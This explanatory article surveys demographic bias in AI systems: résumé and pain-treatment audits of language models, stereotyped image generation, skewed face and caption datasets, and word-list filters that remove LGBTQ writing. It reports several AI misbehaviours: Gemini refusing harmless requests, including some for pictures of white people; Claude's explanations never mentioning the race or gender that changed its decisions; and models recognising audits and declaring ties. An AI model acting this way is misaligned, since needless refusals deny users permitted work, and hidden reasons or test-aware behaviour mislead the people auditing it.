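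The gender score for stories, out of a maximum of 100, was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for one version of the open model InternVL3.5. Even an unbiased model would score above zero, because a job that appears in only four stories will divide unevenly between men and women by chance about 62% of the time. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any single score. For exam questions, GPT-5 scored only 0.5, so the user's apparent gender barely affected its accuracy.

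Image generators must give a person a specific appearance even when the request doesn't describe one. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Federico Bianchi and others that found these programs amplify demographic stereotypes. This can happen even if the training pictures are accurate. If 60% of the doctors in those pictures are men, a generator that always draws the most typical doctor will draw a man every time. Using a more balanced collection of pictures would help, and so would making the generator vary its output. *Wired*'s purple-haired queer people may be another case of a generator making a common feature nearly universal.

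Companies can also push images in the opposite direction. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the program to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Historical photographs of German soldiers are unlikely to have produced those pictures on their own, so a generator's output does not always reflect its training data.

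## Experiments on hiring and medical decisions

Employers who screen applicants with a language model ask it for a score, a choice between two people, or a yes or no. Researchers can easily request the same judgements about invented applicants, but their results differ on which group is disadvantaged. A 2024 study found a strong preference for white names. Many later studies found that models favour women. Some found that models favour Black applicants, and others that they favour women but disadvantage Black men. A large test of pain-treatment decisions in November 2026 found almost no difference between groups.

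### The paired résumé test

Economists first used this test on human employers, sending out applications that differed only in the name and counting the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models in the employer's role, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented applicants. For a coordinator's job, a model might read a profile listing the degree, grades and earlier jobs of a graduate called Emily Walsh, then answer "yes" or "no" to giving her a phone interview. In a separate request, it would read the same profile under the name Lakisha Washington.

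If the two answers match, the pair shows no bias. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave matching answers for about 94% of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap in success rates was:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1%

An earlier field experiment at Fortune 500 companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names. A different result for one pair of names proves little, because a model may react to a particular name rather than to race. Gao and colleagues therefore used many names for each group.

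### The University of Washington study

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so a recruiter can use these models to find the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 résumés, compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and kept the closest 10%. They then checked whether one group appeared among those résumés more often than chance would explain.

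White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were preferred over Black men's in every test. The 85.1% figure is a share of tests, not the chance that a white applicant would be preferred over an equally qualified Black applicant. With enough résumés, even a small preference produces a statistically significant result.

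The outcome also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large public collection of text. When they switched to white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The models may therefore have responded to how familiar a name was, which would fit a scarcity explanation. A Black applicant whose competitors have more common names would still be at a disadvantage. Age may confound the second comparison, because rare white names such as Wilbert and Bennie may suggest an older applicant. Wilson and Caliskan also had to use a substitute dataset to estimate how common each name was, because the training data of the model underlying all three programs is secret.

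### Models that favour women

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similarly qualified white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

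Black women scored above white women and Black men scored below white men. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average for all Black applicants, which was only 0.07 points from the average for white applicants. The team later tested four more models and described the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models favoured women, and most marked down Black men.

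Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels, the preference disappeared, so the names had caused it. The models also chose whichever résumé came first 63.5% of the time.

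An earlier test, *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in health care.

Models' racial and gender preferences sometimes appear only when a prompt resembles a real hiring task. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found very small gaps in interview rates when they used simple prompts that warned models not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

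The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its explanations never mentioned either.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest a change between generations of models. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names, but none of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that year generally favoured white men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall difference by name, although some combinations of model and job may still have produced one.

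### Higher chances of a job, lower pay

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified. But they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar for men.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions. The men's and women's versions also used different wording, so a man might be a "technical lead" where the woman was a "people manager". In a follow-up test of four models, Keita and colleagues changed the wording and the gender cues separately. The wording from the men's versions always raised the estimate. A man's name, title and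 pronouns raised it in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training.

A salary estimate may also be partly a prediction of what someone will be paid. Women earn less than men on average, so a model could predict their pay accurately and still help keep it low if employers based offers on the estimate.

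| Study | Models | Task | Cue | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank by similarity to a job description | First name | White and male names; Black names when white names were equally rare |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later four others | Score one résumé | Name | Women; Black men did worst |
| Karvonen and Marks | Several chatbots and open models | Accept or reject, with realistic details | Name or college | Black and female candidates |
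| Rozado | 22 models | Choose between two résumés | First name | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models | Accept or reject one profile | Name | White and male names in GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, in newer models |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models | Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Men |

### The pain-treatment audit

American doctors tend to undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In one study, half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did gave lower ratings to a Black patient's pain. A model could learn the same bias from medical writing.

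Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested this by telling models to act as doctors. In one case, a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the side is vomiting and can't sit still. The model had to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller. They changed only the patient's identity, stating it in some prompts, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and giving only a name in others, such as Lakisha Washington. They compared each group's results with those for white men.

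Their smaller study tested four open models on six cases. The larger one covered 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. Some models ran with more than one setting, making 24 configurations in all. It made 1,386 comparisons, each between one group and white men. If the comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, about 69 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After a correction for this, none of the 1,386 differences remained significant. The smaller study found no significant difference either.

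Six differences remained statistically significant under a less strict correction, applied within each configuration. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's. With reasoning switched on, it offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

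The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings, where the largest gap on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points. It is weaker for opioids, because the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

#### Random changes and single names

Young and Matthews also asked the same question more than once without changing the patient. The model Ministral 3 changed its pain rating in 35% of these repeated pairs. Across the larger study, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did. An auditor who skipped this check could mistake randomness for bias.

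A single name can also skew a result. In the smaller study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white men's names, and it almost disappeared when the comparison was with the other, Todd Walsh.

The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's identity. When the patient was a white man, Llama 3.2 recommended the high opioid dose in 93% of answers and Gemma 3 in 6%.

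These results come from short, tidy cases, and the GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested were small or older. Bias may also enter through details that differ between groups, such as insurance. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which patient to treat first. The models gave too much weight to such details when those details did not predict the patient's need. A model could therefore ignore a patient's stated race and still disadvantage a group.

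### The complaint that models overcorrect

Many conservatives and some researchers see the preference for women and Black applicants as discrimination. They believe companies have trained models to put diversity ahead of accuracy and merit, at the expense of white people and men. Wang and colleagues call their finding "reverse bias and overdebiasing". Rozado argues that AI systems should treat people equally. Gao and colleagues write that a hiring program that favours any group fails this requirement.

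#### Gemini's images

The best-known example is Google's Gemini. Its pictures of racially diverse German soldiers led Google to pause its generation of images of people in February 2024. It had also drawn Black Vikings, a female pope and American Founding Fathers who weren't white, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people but fulfilled similar requests for other groups. Elon Musk called the program racist, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

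Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google began allowing pictures of people again in August 2024.

Gemini's pictures are strong evidence of overcorrection, because Google admitted that its own tuning had caused them. But Google meant the tuning to solve a real problem, which is that image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes. The episode provides little evidence about hiring, which involves evaluating people rather than generating images.

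#### The July 2025 order

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a "pervasive and destructive" ideology and cites Gemini's pictures without naming Google. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, although a company may prefer to build one model for all its customers.

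The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the government was using its contracts to impose its own views on AI, and that the order would discourage companies from reducing real biases. The order also treats the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of the ideology it opposes, which is itself a political judgement. Removing every correction would not necessarily make a model neutral either. Wilson and Caliskan tested an embedding model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, that had been tuned to find and sort texts, not to answer like a chatbot, and it never favoured Black or female names in the main tests.

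The résumé experiments support a narrower complaint than critics make. Men were at a disadvantage in many tests of who gets the job, and white applicants were in some. But Black men did worst in An and colleagues' tests, and women received lower salary estimates. When a model favours Black or female applicants, it is a weak defence that human employers have often done the opposite, because American job discrimination law also protects white people and men. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

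### Why the results disagree

#### Open and indirect cues

Post-training may teach models to be careful when race or gender is obvious, but not when a cue is indirect. This would explain why models in the dialect experiment praised African Americans by name but disparaged writers of African American English. It also fits Rozado's finding that adding a line stating each applicant's gender raised the women's share of selections from 56.9% to 58.9%. In the pain audit, the only differences that remained significant after any correction came from explicit labels. But DeepSeek's rating gap for Black men was 0.14 points when the prompt gave only a name, almost as large as with a label, so the labels may have mattered less than the corrected results suggest.

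Other results contradict the explanation. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, also has Morehouse on his résumé, though the models tested aren't known to resemble Workday's tools.

Explicitly naming a group can also make bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that describing someone as a dialect speaker increased bias more than showing text in the dialect did. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models associated a Dutch street dialect with names common among people with a migration background. Naming the dialect and the ethnic groups strengthened the association,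 especially in larger models. The association may be partly accurate, so the Dutch result is weaker evidence of prejudice than the German one.

Companies may have focused their corrections on race and gender in American settings and paid less attention to dialects. If so, what a demographic cue refers to matters more than how explicit it is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that conclusions about the same group changed with the cue.

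Simply having a name on a résumé can affect its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. A Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Researchers who compared only the Black names with the nameless résumé could have mistaken this for racial bias.

#### The task

The results on hiring and pay are the clearest evidence that the task matters, because the same models favoured women in hiring and men in pay. GPT-3.5 also favoured women when An and colleagues asked for scores, but men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. Those studies used different résumés and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other résumé studies that used the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender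 bias while the other found none.

AI models can show a stronger preference when they choose between two résumés than when they score each one separately. When the models Rozado tested scored résumés separately, women averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs, but the models chose her in 56.9%. They may use gender to decide between résumés that otherwise seem equally good.

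An earlier study of requests for charity found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. The advantage in ratings was about half as large as in the charity study, and any penalty from ranking in hiring was also smaller. The order in which applicants appeared mattered as much as any demographic difference.

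Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit and declared a tie whenever two applications had identical content. Showing a model two copies of the same résumé may therefore measure how it behaves when it recognises a test. Rozado avoided this problem by using two different résumés and swapping the names.

Bias may also depend on the strength of the application. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash penalised minority freelancers more when they had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills. An audit that used only excellent candidates could miss this.

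#### The model

Models also differ on the same task. When Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, results ranged from a 2.1-point advantage for white names in GPT-3.5 to a 3.0-point advantage for Black names in a small Llama 3.1 model. A larger Llama 3.3 model showed no significant racial gap. But differences between models can't explain why the same model favours women for a job but suggests paying them less.

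The task therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement about gender. The results on race depend on the task, the model, and whether a study separates Black men from Black women. Gao and colleagues combine men and women when measuring racial gaps, so a gap near zero could still hide a penalty for Black men.

#### Whether training caused the preferences

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed models' preference for white names and later moved them closer to neutrality. The order of their results fits this explanation, but newer models also differ from older ones in pretraining text and size. Rozado leaves open whether pretraining, post-training or something else caused the preference for women. Researchers could test the effect of post-training by giving the same résumés to an open model before and after it.

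Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the models' internal activity that differed between Black and white people, and between men and women, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the models read the résumés. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one. This is good evidence that the models were using race and gender to make their decisions, but it doesn't show when in training they learned to favour one group.

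## Who and what is in the training data

The hiring experiments couldn't show where models' preferences came from, partly because companies keep their training data secret. Researchers have instead examined public collections of faces, captioned pictures and web pages. Most early face collections consisted mainly of light-skinned men. Two famous picture collections labeled people with slurs, and captions in a third link Black people with crime out of proportion to their share of the pictures. Researchers know much less about who wrote the text that chatbots learn from.

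### Faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection from the University of Massachusetts, has about 13,000 pictures of people who appeared in the news. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) cites an estimate that about 77.5% of the faces are male and 83.5% are white. In *Diversity in Faces* (2019), IBM researchers compared eight face collections. Six had more men than women, and in all but two, more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned. AgeDB had the highest share of lighter-skinned faces, at 94.6%.

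Later collections came closer to equal numbers of men and women. Men make up 54% of the people in IJB-B, a collection of celebrity pictures and videos described in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020). They make up 55% of the people labelled in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which covers more than half the images in an older collection, WIDER-FACE. White people are still over-represented in WIDER-FAIR. Lighting can change how dark a person looks, as it did in two pictures of Barack Obama, so the labellers recorded ethnicity instead of skin tone. For the same reason, published shares of "lighter" faces are approximate.

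One widely used collection, MORPH, has the opposite skew. In the version used in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), African American men appear in 56,245 of 127,319 pictures, more than white men or women of either race. Black men are common in MORPH because it consists largely of police mugshots, and police photographed so many of them. A head count alone would misleadingly suggest that the collection is unusually inclusive.

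Researchers used LFW mainly to test face-recognition programs rather than train them, so its racial skew hid errors more than it caused them. One system was 97.35% accurate on it. If 16.5% of the test cases involved people who weren't white, and the system made all its mistakes on those cases, its error rate for them would be 16% (2.65 / 16.5).

#### Consent

IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces after critics showed that its software worked badly on darker skin. IBM took almost a million pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) objected that IBM still classified everyone as male or female, and that it measured skull shape, as nineteenth-century race scientists had. IBM had deleted the collection by mid-2020.

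Some early image collections were made with consent. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) names three, including FERET, and accuses Crawford and Paglen of themselves reusing such pictures without permission. But FERET was still not diverse, since its colour version has only a tenth as many Black men as white men. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) still described a lack of varied, realistic pictures collected with consent.

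Meta and Sony paid the people in two newer collections and let them describe themselves. Meta's Casual Conversations (2021) has videos of about 3,000 people, who gave their own age and gender. Sony's FHIBE (2025) has about 10,000 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries, who can withdraw their pictures. Self-description removes the need to guess people's gender and ancestry. But both collections are far too small to train a modern face recogniser, and the companies intended them mainly for testing, so they have improved the measurement of bias more than the training data.

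### Slurs as labels

#### 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2006 researchers at MIT and New York University introduced 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset they built by searching the web for nouns and saving the resulting images at 32 by 32 pixels. The nouns came from WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found in *Large image datasets* that the labels included racist and sexist slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

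Only about one in 40,000 pictures was labeled with the N-word, but a program trained on all the labels would still learn the slur as one of its possible answers. WordNet was right to list the word, because a dictionary should record how people speak, but using it to label people in photographs was a mistake.

The creators apologised and withdrew the collection in the summer of 2020. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to find every offensive image by hand. By then, other works had cited it more than 1,700 times.

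#### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet, presented in 2009, also used WordNet. It has 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 are for people. Crawford and Paglen found a woman in a bikini filed under "slattern, slut" and a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser". ImageNet's hierarchy placed "Bisexual" under "Sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which until 1972 filed books on LGBTQ themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes".

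For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the ImageNet team had 12 graduate students flag any category label that might be unsafe. They flagged 1,593 labels, covering 600,040 pictures. These included words that offend only when someone applies them by guesswork, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", though many news reports treat the total as a count of offensive labels.

Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, and only 158 scored at least four out of five. Labels such as "job candidate" failed because a photograph can't show that someone is looking for work. For such labels, ImageNet's pictures depend on which images search engines return as typical. A search for "Bahamian", for instance, brings up people in traditional costume. Some of the 158 have the same problem. The pictures for "mother", for example, mostly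 show women holding children.

Stanford's servers stopped providing the pictures of people in January 2019. Yang and colleagues planned to delete the unsafe categories and advised researchers to train only on the 158 categories.

The slurs probably affected few products. Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen had to train their own program on the other labels to show the effect of using them. But the subset was also skewed by gender. Software that Prabhu and Birhane ran on it counted 73,746 men and 26,840 women, and women were most prominent in categories such as "bikini" and "brassiere". These counts are approximate because the software guessed gender from faces.

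### Captioned pictures from the web

LAION, a German non-profit, collects links to web pictures together with their alt text, the description a website provides for people who can't see the picture. Its first large collection, LAION-400M, has about 414 million link-and-text pairs. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of a later collection, LAION-5B.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into a search tool for LAION-400M. "Latina" and "Black woman" returned pictures from pornographic websites. Because the search tool might have been at fault, they also checked the text directly. Of 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. "Hot" and "adult" also appear in harmless text, and the audit included no comparison figure for a term such as "white woman".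 The audit is good evidence that the data sexualises Latinas, but it doesn't show how much more it sexualises them than other women.

*SoUnD Framework* (2023) found a similar pattern for queer people: terms for their identities often appeared with sexual topics. "Heterosexuality" did too, and its most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". People seldom write "heterosexual" in an ordinary caption, so the word appears mostly where sex is the subject. Removing sexual material would remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms.

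#### Counting everyone in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find and label about 200 million people in the collection. It labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. About 28% appeared white, four times as many as appeared Black, and the software couldn't assign a race to more than half. On a sample of 648 images, it agreed with human labellers almost as often as they agreed with each other.

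The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share when the caption mentions crime |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| People who appear Middle Eastern | +206% |
| People who appear Black | +51% |
| People who appear Latino | +19% |
| People who appear white | −22% |

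If a group made up 10% of the collection, a 51% increase would bring it to about 15% of the pictures with crime-related captions. The person pictured may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a criminal, but a model that learns only which words and faces go together would still link the group with crime.

The tone of the captions doesn't fit every complaint. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those about men were negative, compared with 21% of those about women. The topics most typical of Black women included poverty, hunger, sports and beauty, while those most typical of white women included pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues take these generic topics as a sign that white people are treated as the default.

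#### Larger collections and later corrections

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested some developers' argument that a large enough dataset dilutes its bad examples. The researchers ran a hate-speech detector on samples from LAION-400M and from a collection of two billion pairs. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, at roughly 0.7% compared with 0.6%.

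The collection's size may not explain the result. LAION had also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture, which could have let in worse text. Some of the detector's scores were also debatable, such as the 90% hate score it gave a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Still, the result contradicts the hope that bad examples become rarer as a collection grows.

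LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. According to LAION (2024), the corrected version omits 2,236 suspect links, and a stricter edition also omits most other explicit pictures, about 3% of the total. The stricter edition probably contains fewer sexualised images of Latinas, but LAION didn't report how the removals affected the depiction of any group. Neither edition was meant to correct captions that link Black people with crime.

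### Who wrote the web's text

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has copied large parts of the web since 2011, and many language models learn from its archive. The April 2021 copy had 3.1 billion pages. Web pages rarely record their author's race, gender or sexual orientation, so nobody knows what share of this text women, Black people or LGBTQ people wrote.

In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men, and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have estimated that women make up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says fewer than 1% of its American editors are Black.

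OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, not on the users' own posts. Young men probably chose much of that text, but they didn't necessarily write it. Wikipedia's editors write its articles, though its rules require them to rely on published sources.

#### "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used these surveys in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The title describes a language model as a program that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They argue that a huge collection of web text isn't necessarily a diverse one, because people drop out at each stage:

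- Some people have little access to the internet.
- Harassment drives others off the sites where they would write.
- Developers favour sources such as Reddit links and Wikipedia.
- Filters then remove some of the pages that marginalised people did write.

What remains, they conclude, over-represents dominant views, and models trained on it will repeat them.

The argument is strong against the assumption that size guarantees diversity, but weaker as a measure of which views the data contains. A survey of who uses a site doesn't measure the views in its text, since both men and women can write feminist or sexist essays. Whether the data "over-represents" a view also depends on the population it is compared with. Web text could be more supportive of gay rights than the world's population but less supportive than Americans are.

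The last step in the argument, from text to model, is the least certain because post-training can change a model's leanings. Many recent models favour women in hiring tests, which is hard to predict from the gender of Wikipedia's editors. The dialect experiment fits the argument better because the prejudice against African American English survived post-training.

#### How often text mentions each group

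In 2023, Meta published counts of demographic terms in Llama 2's pretraining data, which developers rarely do. Among documents with pronouns such as "he", "she" or "they", about 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". Yet "female" appeared in more documents than "male", and the five most common terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ people, as expected if writers tend to name a person's gender or orientation when it differs from what they treat as the default.

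Meta's counts don't show whether the mentions were hostile. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe cite a study that classed about 4% to 5% of a Common Crawl sample as hate speech. Counting every page with at least one phrase from a list of hateful expressions raised the figure to 18%, but this method also counts pages that quote abuse to condemn it. Neither figure shows which groups the pages attacked.

### The Clarifai case

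In 2017 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who later re-audited face-analysis software with Joy Buolamwini, was an intern at Clarifai, an American image-recognition company, where she helped train a program to detect explicit pictures. She told TIME that the program disproportionately flagged harmless pictures of people of colour (*Inioluwa Deborah Raji*).

The company had trained the program using pornography as examples of "unsafe" pictures and stock photographs, the kind sold for advertisements and brochures, as examples of "safe" ones. The people in the pornography were more racially diverse than those in the stock photographs, so the program learned to associate people of colour with unsafe pictures without anyone labelling them as indecent.

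Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe pictures and 1,000 safe ones. People of colour appear in 400 of the unsafe pictures and 100 of the safe ones, and white people appear in the rest. Then 80% of the pictures of people of colour are unsafe (400 / 500), compared with 40% of the pictures of white people (600 / 1,500). Skin colour therefore helps the program predict the label, even though every label is correct.

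People of colour appear in a quarter of the pictures in this example, so an auditor who counted faces across the whole collection might approve it. Adding more pictures of them at random from the same two sources would not fix the problem. Adding 500 stock photographs of people of colour would bring the share of unsafe pictures to 40% for both groups, and skin colour would no longer predict whether a picture is unsafe.

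When Raji raised the problem, colleagues replied that it was hard enough to get any data at all. Clarifai didn't respond to TIME. The account is one insider's recollection, without published error rates or a retraining test. But it includes the source of the data for each label, which few complaints do. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe's results for "Latina" and "Black woman" suggest that developers who rely on pictures from the web could easily repeat the mistake.

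### What a dataset audit cannot show

A skew in the data can match a skew in a model without having caused it. Girrbach and colleagues tried to measure the connection for 2,261 words such as "sailor". For each word, they compared the share of women in the corresponding LAION pictures with how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, linked the word with women. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. Stable Diffusion gave similar results.

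This is better evidence than a single matching example, because it covers thousands of words and CLIP was trained on this same collection. But it doesn't show the data caused 60% or 70% of the bias. If the model doubled every association in the data, the line would fit just as well, and the data would account for only half the strength of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

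Audits also cover only what the auditors decide to count. *SoUnD Framework* cites researcher Sara Hooker's argument that training choices, such as how quickly a model learns or how much developers compress it, can add bias that no inspection of the data would detect.

Withdrawing a harmful collection can make its influence harder to trace. Crawford and Paglen point out that researchers and companies had already downloaded many of the withdrawn collections, and that outsiders can no longer compare the originals with the products built on them.

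Outsiders never had access to the training data of most leading models. LAION noted in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't disclose theirs, and that Meta and Mistral released models without their training data. Researchers can therefore audit Common Crawl, the raw material that many companies start from, but the text a particular model learned from also depends on what the company added and filtered out.

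## How filters and annotators sort the data

Developers filter web text partly to protect the groups it insults. But members of those groups use many of the same words as the people who insult them, so a filter that looks for those words can remove both kinds of writing. In *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026), QueerAF complains that AI systems have started blocking the word "queer" because of its history as a slur, although many LGBTQ people now use it for themselves. The article doesn't name a system or report a test, so audits of filters provide better evidence.

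Suppose a collection has 800 ordinary and 200 hostile sentences about lesbians, and a filter removes 20% of the ordinary ones and half of the hostile ones. The hostile share of what remains falls from 20% to 13.5%, as the developers intended. But the filter has removed 160 ordinary sentences and only 100 hostile ones, so a model trained on the rest has fewer examples of ordinary writing about lesbians.

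### One sentence about a drag queen

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web sentence, apparently from a review, that praises a "blonde baby dyke" character and an "African-American drag queen" character. A baby dyke is a young or newly out lesbian. "Dyke" began as a slur, but many lesbians now use it for themselves.

If "dyke" is on a filter's word list, the program flags any sentence containing it, regardless of this history. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that "dykes" was among the five terms that most often triggered one common list of slurs.

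A classifier scores a sentence based on examples people have labelled. If 90 of the 100 training comments containing "dyke" were labelled toxic, the word alone pushes the score up. Praise in the same sentence should pull it down, but only if the classifier has learned from enough friendly uses of the word. The program removes text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses, such as 0.8.

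In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, automated systems flagged a sentence that the human annotators would have kept. A human reader can see that its writer admires the characters.

### The word list behind C4

C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web and used to train a language model called T5. They deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. The list's compilers had written it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a mistake does little harm.

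Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without the word list. The list removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average, probably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

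Only 31% of a sample of 100,000 deleted pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

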